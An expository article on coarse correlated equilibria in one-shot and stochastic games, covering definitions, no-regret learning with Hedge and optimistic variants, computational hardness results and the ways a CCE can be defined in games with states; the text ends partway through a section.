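# Approximate coarse correlated equilibria in large stochastic games: what is guaranteed and what can be computed

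## Games, states and equilibria: the background

In game theory, a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint plan of play that no player can beat by switching to a strategy of their own before learning which actions the plan assigns them. It relaxes the Nash equilibrium by allowing players to coordinate their random choices. Computer scientists took an interest in CCEs mainly because simple learning rules find them quickly in games whose state does not change.

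A stochastic game has a state that changes during play. The players act and collect rewards, and their actions help determine the next state. For example, two airlines play a stochastic game when they set fares every month and their fleets and customers carry over to the next. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists pricing, advertising and fisheries among the applications. A CCE still exists in such games, but finding one can take far more computation, and how much more depends on the kind of CCE.

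### Three equilibria of a one-shot game

In a one-shot game (also called a normal-form game), $m$ players choose actions simultaneously. Player $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(a)$ from the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$. The notation $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of everyone except player $i$, and $\sigma$ denotes a probability distribution over joint actions.

A Nash equilibrium is a $\sigma$ in which the players randomise independently of one another and nobody gains by switching. For every player $i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$,

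$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})], \qquad \sigma = \sigma_1 \times \cdots \times \sigma_m .$$

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, dropped the independence and introduced what game theorists now call the correlated equilibrium (CE). The usual story involves a mediator who draws $a$ from $\sigma$ and privately tells each player their own part of it. The plan is a CE if everyone wants to obey after hearing their recommendation. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

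$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; 0 .$$

A traffic light is the standard example of a correlated equilibrium. In the version in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017), two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go they each get −5. The light picks one driver at random to go and tells the other to stop. If the other driver obeys the light, a driver who sees green gets 1 by going and 0 by stopping, while a driver who sees red gets −5 by going and 0 by stopping. Each driver therefore does best to obey. If the drivers randomized independently, they could not ensure that exactly one of them goes while giving each an equal chance of being the one.

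Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, relaxed the requirement once more. Each player now chooses between signing up to the plan, sight unseen, and picking an action alone. The plan is a CCE if, for every player $i$ and every action $a_i'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] .$$

This is the Nash inequality, except that $\sigma$ need not be independent across players. The word "coarse" came later. Forges and Ray (2024) trace it to a 2004 book by Young, in an anniversary review that reuses Aumann's title, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*.

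Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because under independent play a recommendation carries no news about the others, and a player who was content beforehand stays content. Every CE is a CCE: fix $a_i'$, add up the CE inequalities over all recommendations $a_i$, and the CCE inequality comes out. With only two actions per player the last two notions coincide, since the sum then has a single term that is not trivially zero. So the traffic light cannot tell them apart, and it takes a third action to see the difference. Forges and Ray give this game, which goes back to Moulin and Vial (the row player's payoff comes first):

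| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Middle | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Suppose the plan selects Top-Left, Middle-Centre or Bottom-Right with probability one third each. Each player's expected payoff is then 4. If only the row player opts out, Top and Middle each yield 8/3 on average and Bottom yields 1. The column player's options are just as poor. Neither player gains by opting out alone, so the plan is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a row player told to play Bottom can infer that the column player will play Right, and would rather have the 4 from Top than the 2 from Bottom. The only CE of this game is Top-Left, which gives each player 3.

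So a CCE can leave everyone better off than any CE. It can also look odd, because the plan has the row player use Bottom a third of the time even though Top is better for that player whatever the column player does. A row player free to reconsider would never play Bottom. Forges and Ray point out that the concept requires some commitment from the players, and a CCE seems only as credible as that commitment. Roughgarden gives another reason to take CCEs seriously. Many proofs that equilibrium play loses at most a bounded share of the best achievable total payoff follow a common template, and every bound proved that way also holds for all CCEs.

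### Approximate equilibria

Learning rules and numerical methods rarely land on an exact equilibrium, so most results concern an ε-CCE, a distribution from which no player can gain more than ε by committing to an action of their own. The CCE gap measures how far a given $\sigma$ is from the exact notion:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\sigma) \;=\; \max_{i}\, \max_{a_i'} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \Big).$$

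An ε-CCE has a gap of at most ε, and an exact CCE has a gap of zero or less. In the three-by-three game above, the gap is 8/3 − 4 = −4/3, so players would do strictly worse by opting out. A given ε is large or small only relative to the payoffs, which theorists usually scale to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, before stating a bound.

### Adding states

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. In its modern form, a stochastic game has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions for each player. All players observe the current state $s$. When they choose joint action $a$, each player $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$.

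The total reward also has to stay finite. One way to ensure this is to stop after a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon. Players can then add up their rewards, as MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) notes. The other way is to let play go on forever and multiply rewards at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Shapley's version, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry describes it, had a non-zero chance of ending at every step. If such a game continues after each step with probability $\gamma$, the expected total reward is the discounted sum.

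A policy is a rule that tells a player how to act, possibly at random, in each situation the game can reach. Policies differ in how much they may remember, a matter that turns out to be important later; the simplest look only at the current state. Write $\pi$ for a joint policy. Its value to player $i$ from state $s$ is the reward that player can expect from there on:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big],$$

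or, with a finite horizon, the same sum cut off after $H$ steps and without the discount.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through an example small enough to do by hand. The game is zero-sum, with two states, two players with two actions each, and a discount factor of 0.9. In state 0 they play matching pennies, where the row player gets 1 if the two choices match and −1 if they differ. In state 1 the row player's first action yields 0 if the column player picks their first action and 3 if they pick their second. The row player's second action yields 2 and −1 in the same two cases. After each step the game switches to the other state.

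Suppose the row player always picks the first action with probability 0.8 and the column player with probability 0.25. The row player then averages −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1, so

$$V(0) = -0.3 + 0.9\,V(1), \qquad V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9\,V(0),$$

which gives $V(0) \approx 6.71$ and $V(1) \approx 7.79$. Neither player is doing well against the other. Starting from state 0, the row player could earn 13.29 against this column player, a gain of 6.58. The column player could hold this row player down to −1.26, a gain of 7.97. The CCE gap of this pair of policies is the larger number, 7.97. When both play optimally, the row player gets 4.74 from state 0 and 5.26 from state 1.

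The states in that game alternate whatever the players do, so nobody has to think ahead. If the game instead moves from state 0 to state 1 only when the pennies match, and otherwise stays in state 0, a match earns the row player a point and also a move to state 1, which is the better state for that player. The difference between matching and not matching rises from 2 to about 2.62, and the row player's value from state 0 under optimal play falls from 4.74 to 3.10. Each state is now a one-shot game whose payoffs include the value of the next state. That value depends on how everyone will behave there, and this circular dependence causes most of the difficulty with equilibria in stochastic games.

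Shapley showed that two-player zero-sum games of this kind always have a value, and that both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. In 1964 Fink and Takahashi proved that an equilibrium in such policies also exists for any number of players with arbitrary rewards. But, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, only existence carries over. Shapley's proof includes a procedure that converges to the solution at a steady rate, whereas the general proof uses a fixed-point argument that gives no practical way to find an equilibrium.

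### What "large" means

The size of a stochastic game depends on the number of states $S$, the number of players $m$, the number of actions per player $A$, and the horizon $H$. Increasing these numbers does not make the game harder to the same degree. In discounted games, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the horizon, so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) notes that states, actions and horizon can each be extraordinarily large even with a single decision-maker.

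The number of players is the most obvious obstacle to computation, because $m$ players with $A$ actions each have $A^m$ joint actions in every state. Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, and twenty have about 95 trillion, which is too many for any algorithm that has to read the full table of rewards. Theorists call this exponential growth the curse of many players.

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and the horizon. A player who picks one action for each state and step has $A^{SH}$ policies to choose from. With 20 states, 10 steps and 5 actions, that is $5^{200}$, or roughly $6 \times 10^{139}$. Writing down one policy takes only 200 entries, though, so an algorithm may be able to avoid listing them all. Much of the theory is about when that is possible.

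### Hard to find, though certain to exist

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps takes a million, while one that takes $2^n$ steps takes about $10^{30}$.

The usual evidence that a problem has no efficient algorithm is a proof that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Finding a Nash equilibrium is probably not NP-hard. Many NP problems are hard partly because they may have no solution, whereas a Nash equilibrium always exists. Roughgarden explains an argument by Megiddo and Papadimitriou that makes this precise. Suppose we could translate logical formulas into games so that we could tell from any equilibrium of the game whether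 the formula could be satisfied. Then for every unsatisfiable formula, an equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that the formula cannot be satisfied. Hardly anyone believes that such proofs always exist.

Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD to fill this gap. Its model problem, End-of-the-Line, involves $2^n$ points, each with at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. The input gives two small circuits instead of listing the arrows. For any point, one circuit computes where the arrow out of it leads, and the other computes where the arrow into it comes from. The input also includes one point that has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another point where a line begins or ends.

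Such an end must exist. A path that follows the arrows from the given start cannot return to a point it has already visited, because that point would then have two incoming arrows, or one if it is the start, which has none. Since there are finitely many points, the path must stop. But the proof gives no faster way to find the end than following the path, which may run through exponentially many points. With $n = 100$, this could take a machine running at a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

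PPAD consists of the problems that translate efficiently into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and then Chen and Deng, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPAD, even with two players. Later work extended this to approximate equilibria whose error shrinks only as an inverse power of the size of the game. No one has proved that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. The evidence for this consists of the long failure to find one, proofs that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries if it can use the circuits only as black boxes, and results that derive the hardness of PPAD from strong cryptographic assumptions.

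### The puzzle

In a one-shot game, a CCE is easy to compute. Its defining inequalities are linear in $\sigma$, so a linear program finds an exact CCE in time polynomial in the number of joint actions. That number grows exponentially with the number of players, but Roughgarden describes a method that avoids listing the joint actions and computes an exact CE, and hence a CCE, in polynomial time for most games with a compact description. Players can also reach an approximate CCE without a central computer. If each follows a simple no-regret learning rule, their average play is an ε-CCE after a number of rounds of order $(\log A)/\varepsilon^2$, whatever the payoffs. There is no comparable result for Nash equilibrium. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (2026) conjectures that efficiently computable learning dynamics that always converge to Nash equilibrium would make every problem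 in PPAD easy, and proves similar consequences for three families of dynamics.

The weakest of the three notions has the most general guarantee, and that guarantee formally extends to games with states. If every policy is treated as a single action, the stochastic game becomes a one-shot game to which the guarantee applies. There are $A^{SH}$ policies, but the number of rounds stays reasonable because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only $SH \log A$. However, the standard learning rule keeps a separate weight for every action, so it would need $A^{SH}$ weights. The obvious alternative is to learn in each state separately, but then the payoffs in one state keep shifting as play in the others changes, as they did in the modified pennies game.

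The difficulty extends beyond the two most obvious methods. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) considers one natural kind of CCE in discounted games, a mixture of a modest number of policies in each of which the players randomise independently. It shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a CCE would also find approximate Nash equilibria of ordinary two-player games in polynomial time. In games with states, a seemingly mild restriction on a CCE can therefore bring back the difficulty of computing Nash equilibria, which CCEs were meant to avoid.

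## What no-regret learning guarantees in a one-shot game

Suppose the players of a one-shot game play it over and over. In round $t$, each player $i$ chooses a mixed strategy $x_i^t$, which is a probability distribution over their own actions. The player then learns what each of those actions would have earned on average against the strategies the others chose. Regret is the amount by which the best single action, repeated in every round, would have beaten what the player actually earned. After $T$ rounds, the average regret is

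$$\bar R_i \;=\; \max_{a_i'}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(a_i', x_{-i}^t) - u_i(x^t)\big].$$

A no-regret rule brings this average down to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. The benchmark is a single fixed action because no rule can guarantee matching the best sequence of actions in hindsight. In Roughgarden's example, an opponent flips a coin each round to decide which of two actions has a payoff of 1 and which has a payoff of 0. Any rule then averages about half a point per round, as does either fixed action, while the best sequence in hindsight gets a full point every round.

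### From regret to equilibrium

Let $\bar\sigma$ be the average play over the $T$ rounds. To draw from it, pick one of the rounds at random and let every player draw an action from their strategy in that round. The players randomise independently within the round, but their actions are correlated because they all use the same round.

If every player's average regret is at most ε, then $\bar\sigma$ is an ε-CCE. To see why, take any player $i$ and any action $a_i'$. By committing to $a_i'$ while the others follow $\bar\sigma$, the player would gain

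$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\bar\sigma}[u_i(a)] \;=\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_i(a_i',x_{-i}^t)-u_i(x^t)\big] \;\le\; \bar R_i \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

The proof makes no assumption about how the players chose their strategies, so different players may use different rules. The converse also holds, because the CCE gap of average play equals the largest average regret among the players.

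### Hedge

The standard no-regret rule is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights or exponential weights. A player gives every action a weight of 1 at the start and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. If action $a$ would have earned $u_t(a)$ in round $t$, the player updates its weight by

$$w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a)\,e^{\eta u_t(a)},$$

where the learning rate $\eta > 0$ controls how fast the player reacts. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $A$ actions and $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln A/T}$, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most

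$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln A}{2T}} .$$

Roughgarden gives this bound up to a constant and refers to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 book *Prediction, Learning, and Games* for the proof, which is short. Let $W_t$ be the sum of all the weights at the start of round $t$, so $W_1 = A$. In each round the sum grows by the factor $\sum_a x^t(a)e^{\eta u_t(a)}$. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, puts this factor at no more than $e^{\eta g_t+\eta^2/8}$, where $g_t$ is the player's expected payoff in that round. If $G$ is the player's total payoff, the final sum is therefore at most $A\,e^{\eta G+\eta^2T/8}$. It is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action, which is $e^{\eta G^*}$ if that action would have earned $G^*$ in total. Taking logarithms gives

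$$G^*-G \;\le\; \frac{\ln A}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the stated learning rate minimises the right-hand side.

With ten actions and ε = 0.1, the bound requires $T \ge \ln 10/(2\times 0.1^2)\approx 115.1$, so 116 rounds are enough. The learning rate is then about 0.4, so an action with payoff 1 in a round gains about 49% in weight relative to one with payoff 0.

This calculation does not depend on the number of players. Twenty players with ten actions each have $10^{20}$ joint actions, yet 116 rounds still suffice. The resulting ε-CCE is called sparse because it mixes only 116 product distributions, each described by 200 numbers. Computing an action's exact average payoff could require summing over $10^{19}$ combinations of the other players' actions. Players can avoid this by each sampling an action and evaluating their own ten alternatives against the others' sampled actions. Roughgarden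 notes that results of this kind usually carry over, with high probability, to players who see only such samples.

No rule can improve on Hedge by more than a constant factor against arbitrary opponents. If an opponent sets every action's payoff by a separate coin flip in each round, the payoffs are unpredictable, but the best of the $A$ actions will still beat the average by an amount of order $\sqrt{T\log A}$ through luck alone.

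### Faster rates when everyone is learning

When all players use Hedge, their payoffs are more predictable than coin flips. An action's average payoff changes only when the other players change their strategies, which they do gradually, so the last round's payoffs predict the next round's fairly well. Optimistic Hedge uses this by counting the latest payoffs twice when it sets the new probabilities.

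In 2015 Syrgkanis and colleagues showed that optimistic rules of this kind reduce each player's total regret from order $\sqrt T$ to order $T^{1/4}$. They also bounded the sum of all players' regrets by a constant. But a CCE requires every player's regret to be small, and a small sum doesn't ensure this, because one player's very negative regret can cancel out another's large positive regret. Soleymani and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, describe keeping every player's regret small as much harder. They address this by slowing the learning of any player who is doing too well.

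Until 2026, every known bound on individual regret in general games grew with the number of rounds. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) then independently introduced rules whose total regret stays below a constant however long play lasts. Both rules predict the next payoffs with a formula that gets more complex as the number of players grows. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) achieved a much smaller constant using only the previous round. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) matched that constant, up to a numerical factor, by adjusting the learning rate of Optimistic Hedge.

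| Rule | Each player's total regret, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Hedge | $\sqrt{T\log A}$ |
| Optimistic rules (2015 analysis) | $\sqrt m\,\log A\;T^{1/4}$ |
| Optimistic Hedge (2021 analysis) | $m\log A\,\log^4T$ |
| Soleymani and colleagues | $m\log^2A\,\log T$ |
| Liu and colleagues | $m^{21}\log^4A$ |
| Abbadi and colleagues | $m^3\log^2A$ |
| Soleymani and Piliouras | $\sqrt m\,\log A$ |
| Ha and Luo | $\sqrt m\,\log A$ |

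Here $m$ is the number of players, and dividing a bound by $T$ gives the error of the CCE. With constant regret, the error falls like $1/T$, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many under Hedge's bound. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) shows that in two-player games with $A$ actions per player, the error after $T$ rounds can be as large as $\log_2 A/(24T)$. This matches the upper bound for Optimistic Hedge up to a constant factor, which leaves little room for improvement in two-player games.

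These rates are easy to overrate because their constants are large. Soleymani and Piliouras prove an error of at most $96\sqrt m\,(2+\ln A)/T$. For two players with ten actions each and ε = 0.1, this bound requires 5,842 rounds, while plain Hedge's requires 116. For this game, their bound is better than Hedge's only when ε is below about 0.002. At ε = 0.001, it requires about 584,000 rounds and Hedge's about 1.15 million. The 2021 bound needs even more rounds to improve on Hedge's, since $\log^4 T$ is larger than $\sqrt T$ until $T$ reaches roughly 200 billion. These are all worst-case guarantees, and actual play may converge much sooner.

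A regret bound independent of $T$ can still be very large. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proved that Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate also has regret that stays bounded over time, but left open how the bound depends on the size of the game. Dagan and colleagues then found games with three or more players in which the regret grows exponentially in the number of players times the number of actions. Ha and Luo's adaptive learning rate avoids this exponential growth. The fast rates also assume that every player follows the same rule and sees exact average payoffs. Extending them to stochastic games requires more coordination among the players.

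### Average play, separate play and the last round

The theorem applies to play averaged over all rounds, not to the last round alone. In any single round the players randomise independently, and a CCE with independent randomisation is a Nash equilibrium. If the last round of Hedge were always an ε-CCE, Hedge would quickly find approximate Nash equilibria in every game, which the PPAD results make very unlikely when ε is small. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that play can remain chaotic from round to round, even in very small games whose players meet the stricter regret condition for a CE at the best possible rate.

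The same reasoning rules out another shortcut, in which each player keeps only their own average strategy and randomises independently. Suppose the two drivers at the crossing take turns to go. Their average joint play is the traffic-light plan, which gives each of them 0.5. Each driver goes half the time, but if they did so independently, each would average −1 and could gain a full point by always stopping.

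Two-player zero-sum games are the main exception. Suppose both players have average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ and the row player's average payoff is $v$. Then the row player can get at most $v+\varepsilon$ against the column player's average strategy, and the row player's own average strategy guarantees at least $v-\varepsilon$. If both players use their average strategies, the row player's payoff is between these two bounds, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching. The average strategies therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium, even though the players never coordinated.

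Average play approaches the set of CCEs but may keep moving within it rather than settle on one. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, illustrate this with a game due to Shapley, a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which a player gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing or tying. In its only Nash equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random. For a broad class of no-regret rules, the players' average strategies either approach that equilibrium or circle a fixed hexagon forever.

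Steering play towards a chosen CCE requires more than no-regret learning. In *Learning to Play Efficient Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2018), Borowski, Marden and Shamma designed a rule that leads to an efficient CCE with high probability. The rule relies on a random signal that all the players observe.

### A CCE made entirely of dominated actions

Where play ends up in the set matters, because the set can contain some very strange plans. In the following game each of two players picks 1, 2, 1′ or 2′. Both earn 1 if the numbers match, ignoring the primes, and a player who picks a primed action loses 0.1. The row player's payoffs are:

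| | 1 | 2 | 1′ | 2′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **1′** | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| **2′** | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

Both primed actions are strictly dominated, because a player does better by dropping the prime whatever the other player does. Suppose a plan selects (1′, 1′) or (2′, 2′) with probability one half each, so both players earn 0.9. A player who opts out has to commit to one number without knowing which the plan will select, so they match only half the time and earn at most 0.5, by playing 1 or 2. The plan is therefore a CCE with a gap of −0.4, even though it uses only strictly dominated actions.

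The general point comes from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk. In their version of this game, which has duplicate actions with a penalty, the plan remains a CCE for any penalty up to 0.5. At a penalty of 0.5, the players earn a total of 1 when they could have earned 2. The plan remains a CCE because a player must follow it to learn which number to pick. As in the three-by-three game, a player who could reconsider after learning the number would switch, so no CE uses a strictly dominated action.

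Learning with Hedge could not lead to such a plan, because action 1 earns 0.1 more than 1′ in every round. After $t$ rounds the weight of 1′ is only $e^{-0.1\eta t}$ times that of 1, so the probability of playing a primed action tends to zero. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that many other natural rules also eliminate dominated actions. But the no-regret property alone does not ensure this. Piliouras and colleagues construct no-regret rules that converge to CCEs consisting only of strictly dominated actions. In the game above, one such rule alternates between 1′ and 2′ on a fixed schedule and switches permanently to Hedge if the other player departs from the schedule. A player who follows this rule has vanishing regret against any opponent, and two players who both follow it play primed actions forever.

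### Finding a good CCE

A CCE with the highest total payoff, or welfare, is easy to compute directly when the game is small enough to list every joint action, because the linear program that finds a CCE can also maximise welfare. Games with many players are usually described compactly instead, for instance as a network in which each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that for compactly described games in general, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any CCE has higher welfare than the worst one.

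The proof starts from a compact game in which it is NP-hard to decide whether some joint action reaches a total payoff of at least $V$. It then gives each player one additional action, a safe option. If nobody chooses it, the players share the total payoff equally. If only one player chooses it, that player receives $V/m$. If several players choose it, each of them receives $\delta/m$, where $\delta$ is smaller than $V$ but at least $V/m$. In both of these cases, the other players get nothing.

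If everyone takes the safe option, nobody gains by leaving, so this is an equilibrium, with welfare $\delta$. It is also the worst CCE. Suppose some original joint action has a total payoff of at least $V$. The best such joint action is also an equilibrium, since a player who switched to the safe option would get only $V/m$, and its welfare is higher than $\delta$. Conversely, a CCE with welfare above $\delta$ must sometimes select original joint actions. When it does, a player who had committed to the safe option would have received $V/m$, and in all other cases the player would have lost nothing by committing. For no player to gain from this commitment, the original joint actions that the CCE selects must have an average total payoff of at least $V$, so at least one of them reaches $V$. Finding out whether a better CCE exists therefore settles the NP-hard question of whether some original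 joint action has a total payoff of at least $V$.

Barman and Ligett extend the result to approximate CCEs and to potential games, which are usually considered easy. Aggregative games are an exception. In these games, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as total output in a market, and Barman and Ligett compute an approximate CE with nearly optimal welfare in polynomial time. In general, though, no fast algorithm or learning rule is guaranteed to beat the welfare of the worst CCE unless NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms. Borowski, Marden and Shamma's rule therefore cannot be expected to reach an efficient CCE quickly in every game.

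How much this matters depends on how bad the worst CCE is, and in some games it is not so bad. Let $c_i(a)$ be player $i$'s cost at joint action $a$, let $C(a)$ be the total over all players, and let $b$ be the joint action with the lowest total. Roughgarden calls a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\mu<1$, if every joint action $a$ satisfies

$$\mu\,C(a)+\lambda\,C(b)\;\ge\;\sum_i c_i(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

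The right-hand side adds up what each player would pay by switching alone to their part of the best joint action. In a CCE $\sigma$, no player expects to save anything by committing to that switch, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[C(a)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\Big[\sum_i c_i(b_i,a_{-i})\Big]\;\le\;\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}[C(a)]+\lambda\,C(b),$$

and the expected total cost is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the minimum. For an ε-CCE the bound rises by $m\varepsilon/(1-\mu)$. The best-known case is a road network in which the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of the number of cars, neither of them negative. Such games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so no CCE causes more than 2.5 times the minimum total delay.

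This is compatible with Barman and Ligett's result that finding a CCE better than the worst is hard, because smoothness limits how bad the worst one can be. In a smooth game, any CCE that Hedge reaches is therefore within a known factor of optimal. Piliouras and colleagues caution that this factor can depend on apparently minor assumptions. If the constant term in a road's delay can be negative, with all delays still positive and increasing, the factor has no upper limit even with two players and two routes each. They also find smooth games in which no-regret play converges to strictly dominated actions, so a welfare bound does not guarantee reasonable behaviour.

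### A stochastic game as one huge one-shot game

Everything so far also applies to a stochastic game if the players treat whole policies as actions. A Markov policy specifies an action for each state and step, so with 10 states, 10 steps and 2 actions, each player has $2^{100}$ of them. Each player picks one before the game starts, and the payoff is the total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

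Hedge then needs

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 2^{100}}{2\times0.1^2}\;\approx\;3{,}466$$

rounds to reach ε = 0.1, only about thirty times as many as with ten actions. But it must keep a weight for each of about $1.27\times10^{30}$ policies, far too many to update even once. With 20 steps instead of 10, the number of rounds merely doubles, while the number of weights rises to about $1.6\times10^{60}$.

In some games the players can run Hedge without storing all the weights. Suppose a strategy consisted of 100 separate two-way choices, each adding its own amount to the payoff. Every weight would then be a product of 100 factors, and the sum of all $2^{100}$ weights would equal a product of 100 two-term sums, which is quick to compute. Ha and Luo's version of Hedge uses a more general form of this idea to run efficiently in games that unfold as a tree of moves, among others. The payoff of a Markov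 policy is not a sum of separate contributions from each choice. What a player earns from a choice in a given state at step 5 depends on whether the game reaches that state, which depends on everyone's earlier choices. Learning with low regret in such an environment is itself a hard problem.

An ε-CCE can be small enough to write down even when the game is large. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, proved that every game with $m$ players and $A$ actions each has an ε-CCE that chooses uniformly from a list of just over $2(\ln A+\ln m)/\varepsilon^2$ joint actions. They draw the list at random from an exact CCE and show that, with positive probability, no player's gain from any commitment exceeds ε. For two players in the game above, the list has 14,002 pairs of policies. Each pair takes 200 bits, so the whole ε-CCE would fit in about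 350 kilobytes. However, producing the list by their method requires already having an exact CCE to sample from.

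## What a coarse correlated equilibrium means when the game has states

A player who rejects the plan in a one-shot game picks a single action, but in a stochastic game they must choose a whole policy. The definition of a CCE must also settle several questions that don't arise in one-shot games: what the plan may depend on, what a deviator may remember, from which states the players judge the plan, and when they learn their recommendations. Researchers have answered these questions differently, so two theorems about "CCE in stochastic games" may concern quite different objects.

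### What the plan may depend on

A joint policy gives a distribution over joint actions for every situation the players can face. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) work mainly with two kinds in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*. A stationary Markov policy depends only on the current state, so a single table $\pi(a \mid s)$ describes it. A nonstationary Markov policy also depends on the step number $h$ and has a separate table $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ for each step. Under either kind, the players draw a new joint action at every step. Their actions may be correlated within a draw, but given the current state, each draw is independent of earlier ones.

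A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far. An airline that matches any fare cut its rival made last month follows such a policy, unless the state already records last month's fares.

The players can also draw one random number before play begins, visible to all of them, and use it to choose a joint policy from a list, which they then follow to the end. This number is called a common seed. The average play of no-regret learners has this form, with the number of the round as the seed. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Markov games are another name for stochastic games) that such a mixture is generally not a Markov policy, even if every policy on the list is. The seed links what the players do in different states and on different visits to the same state. For example,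 if two drivers meet at the same crossing every day, a traffic light that makes a new random choice between them each day is a stationary Markov policy, but a single coin flip that decides who goes for the whole year is not.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, study mixtures of product policies, in which the players randomise independently once they know the seed. The form of the plan largely determines how hard it is to find one:

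| Form of the joint policy | What the joint action at a step depends on | Computing an ε-CCE |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary Markov | Current state | PPAD-hard, even with two players |
| Nonstationary Markov | Current state and step number | Polynomial time |
| History-dependent | Everything so far | Polynomial time |
| Common-seed mixture of product policies | The seed and whatever the selected policy uses | PPAD-hard if the list must be short |

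Existence is not the problem, because the stationary Nash equilibrium of Fink and Takahashi qualifies under all four headings.

### What a deviator may remember

When the other players follow a Markov policy, a deviator gains nothing from remembering the past. The others' actions depend only on the current state and step, so the deviator faces a single-player Markov decision process, which always has an optimal Markov policy.

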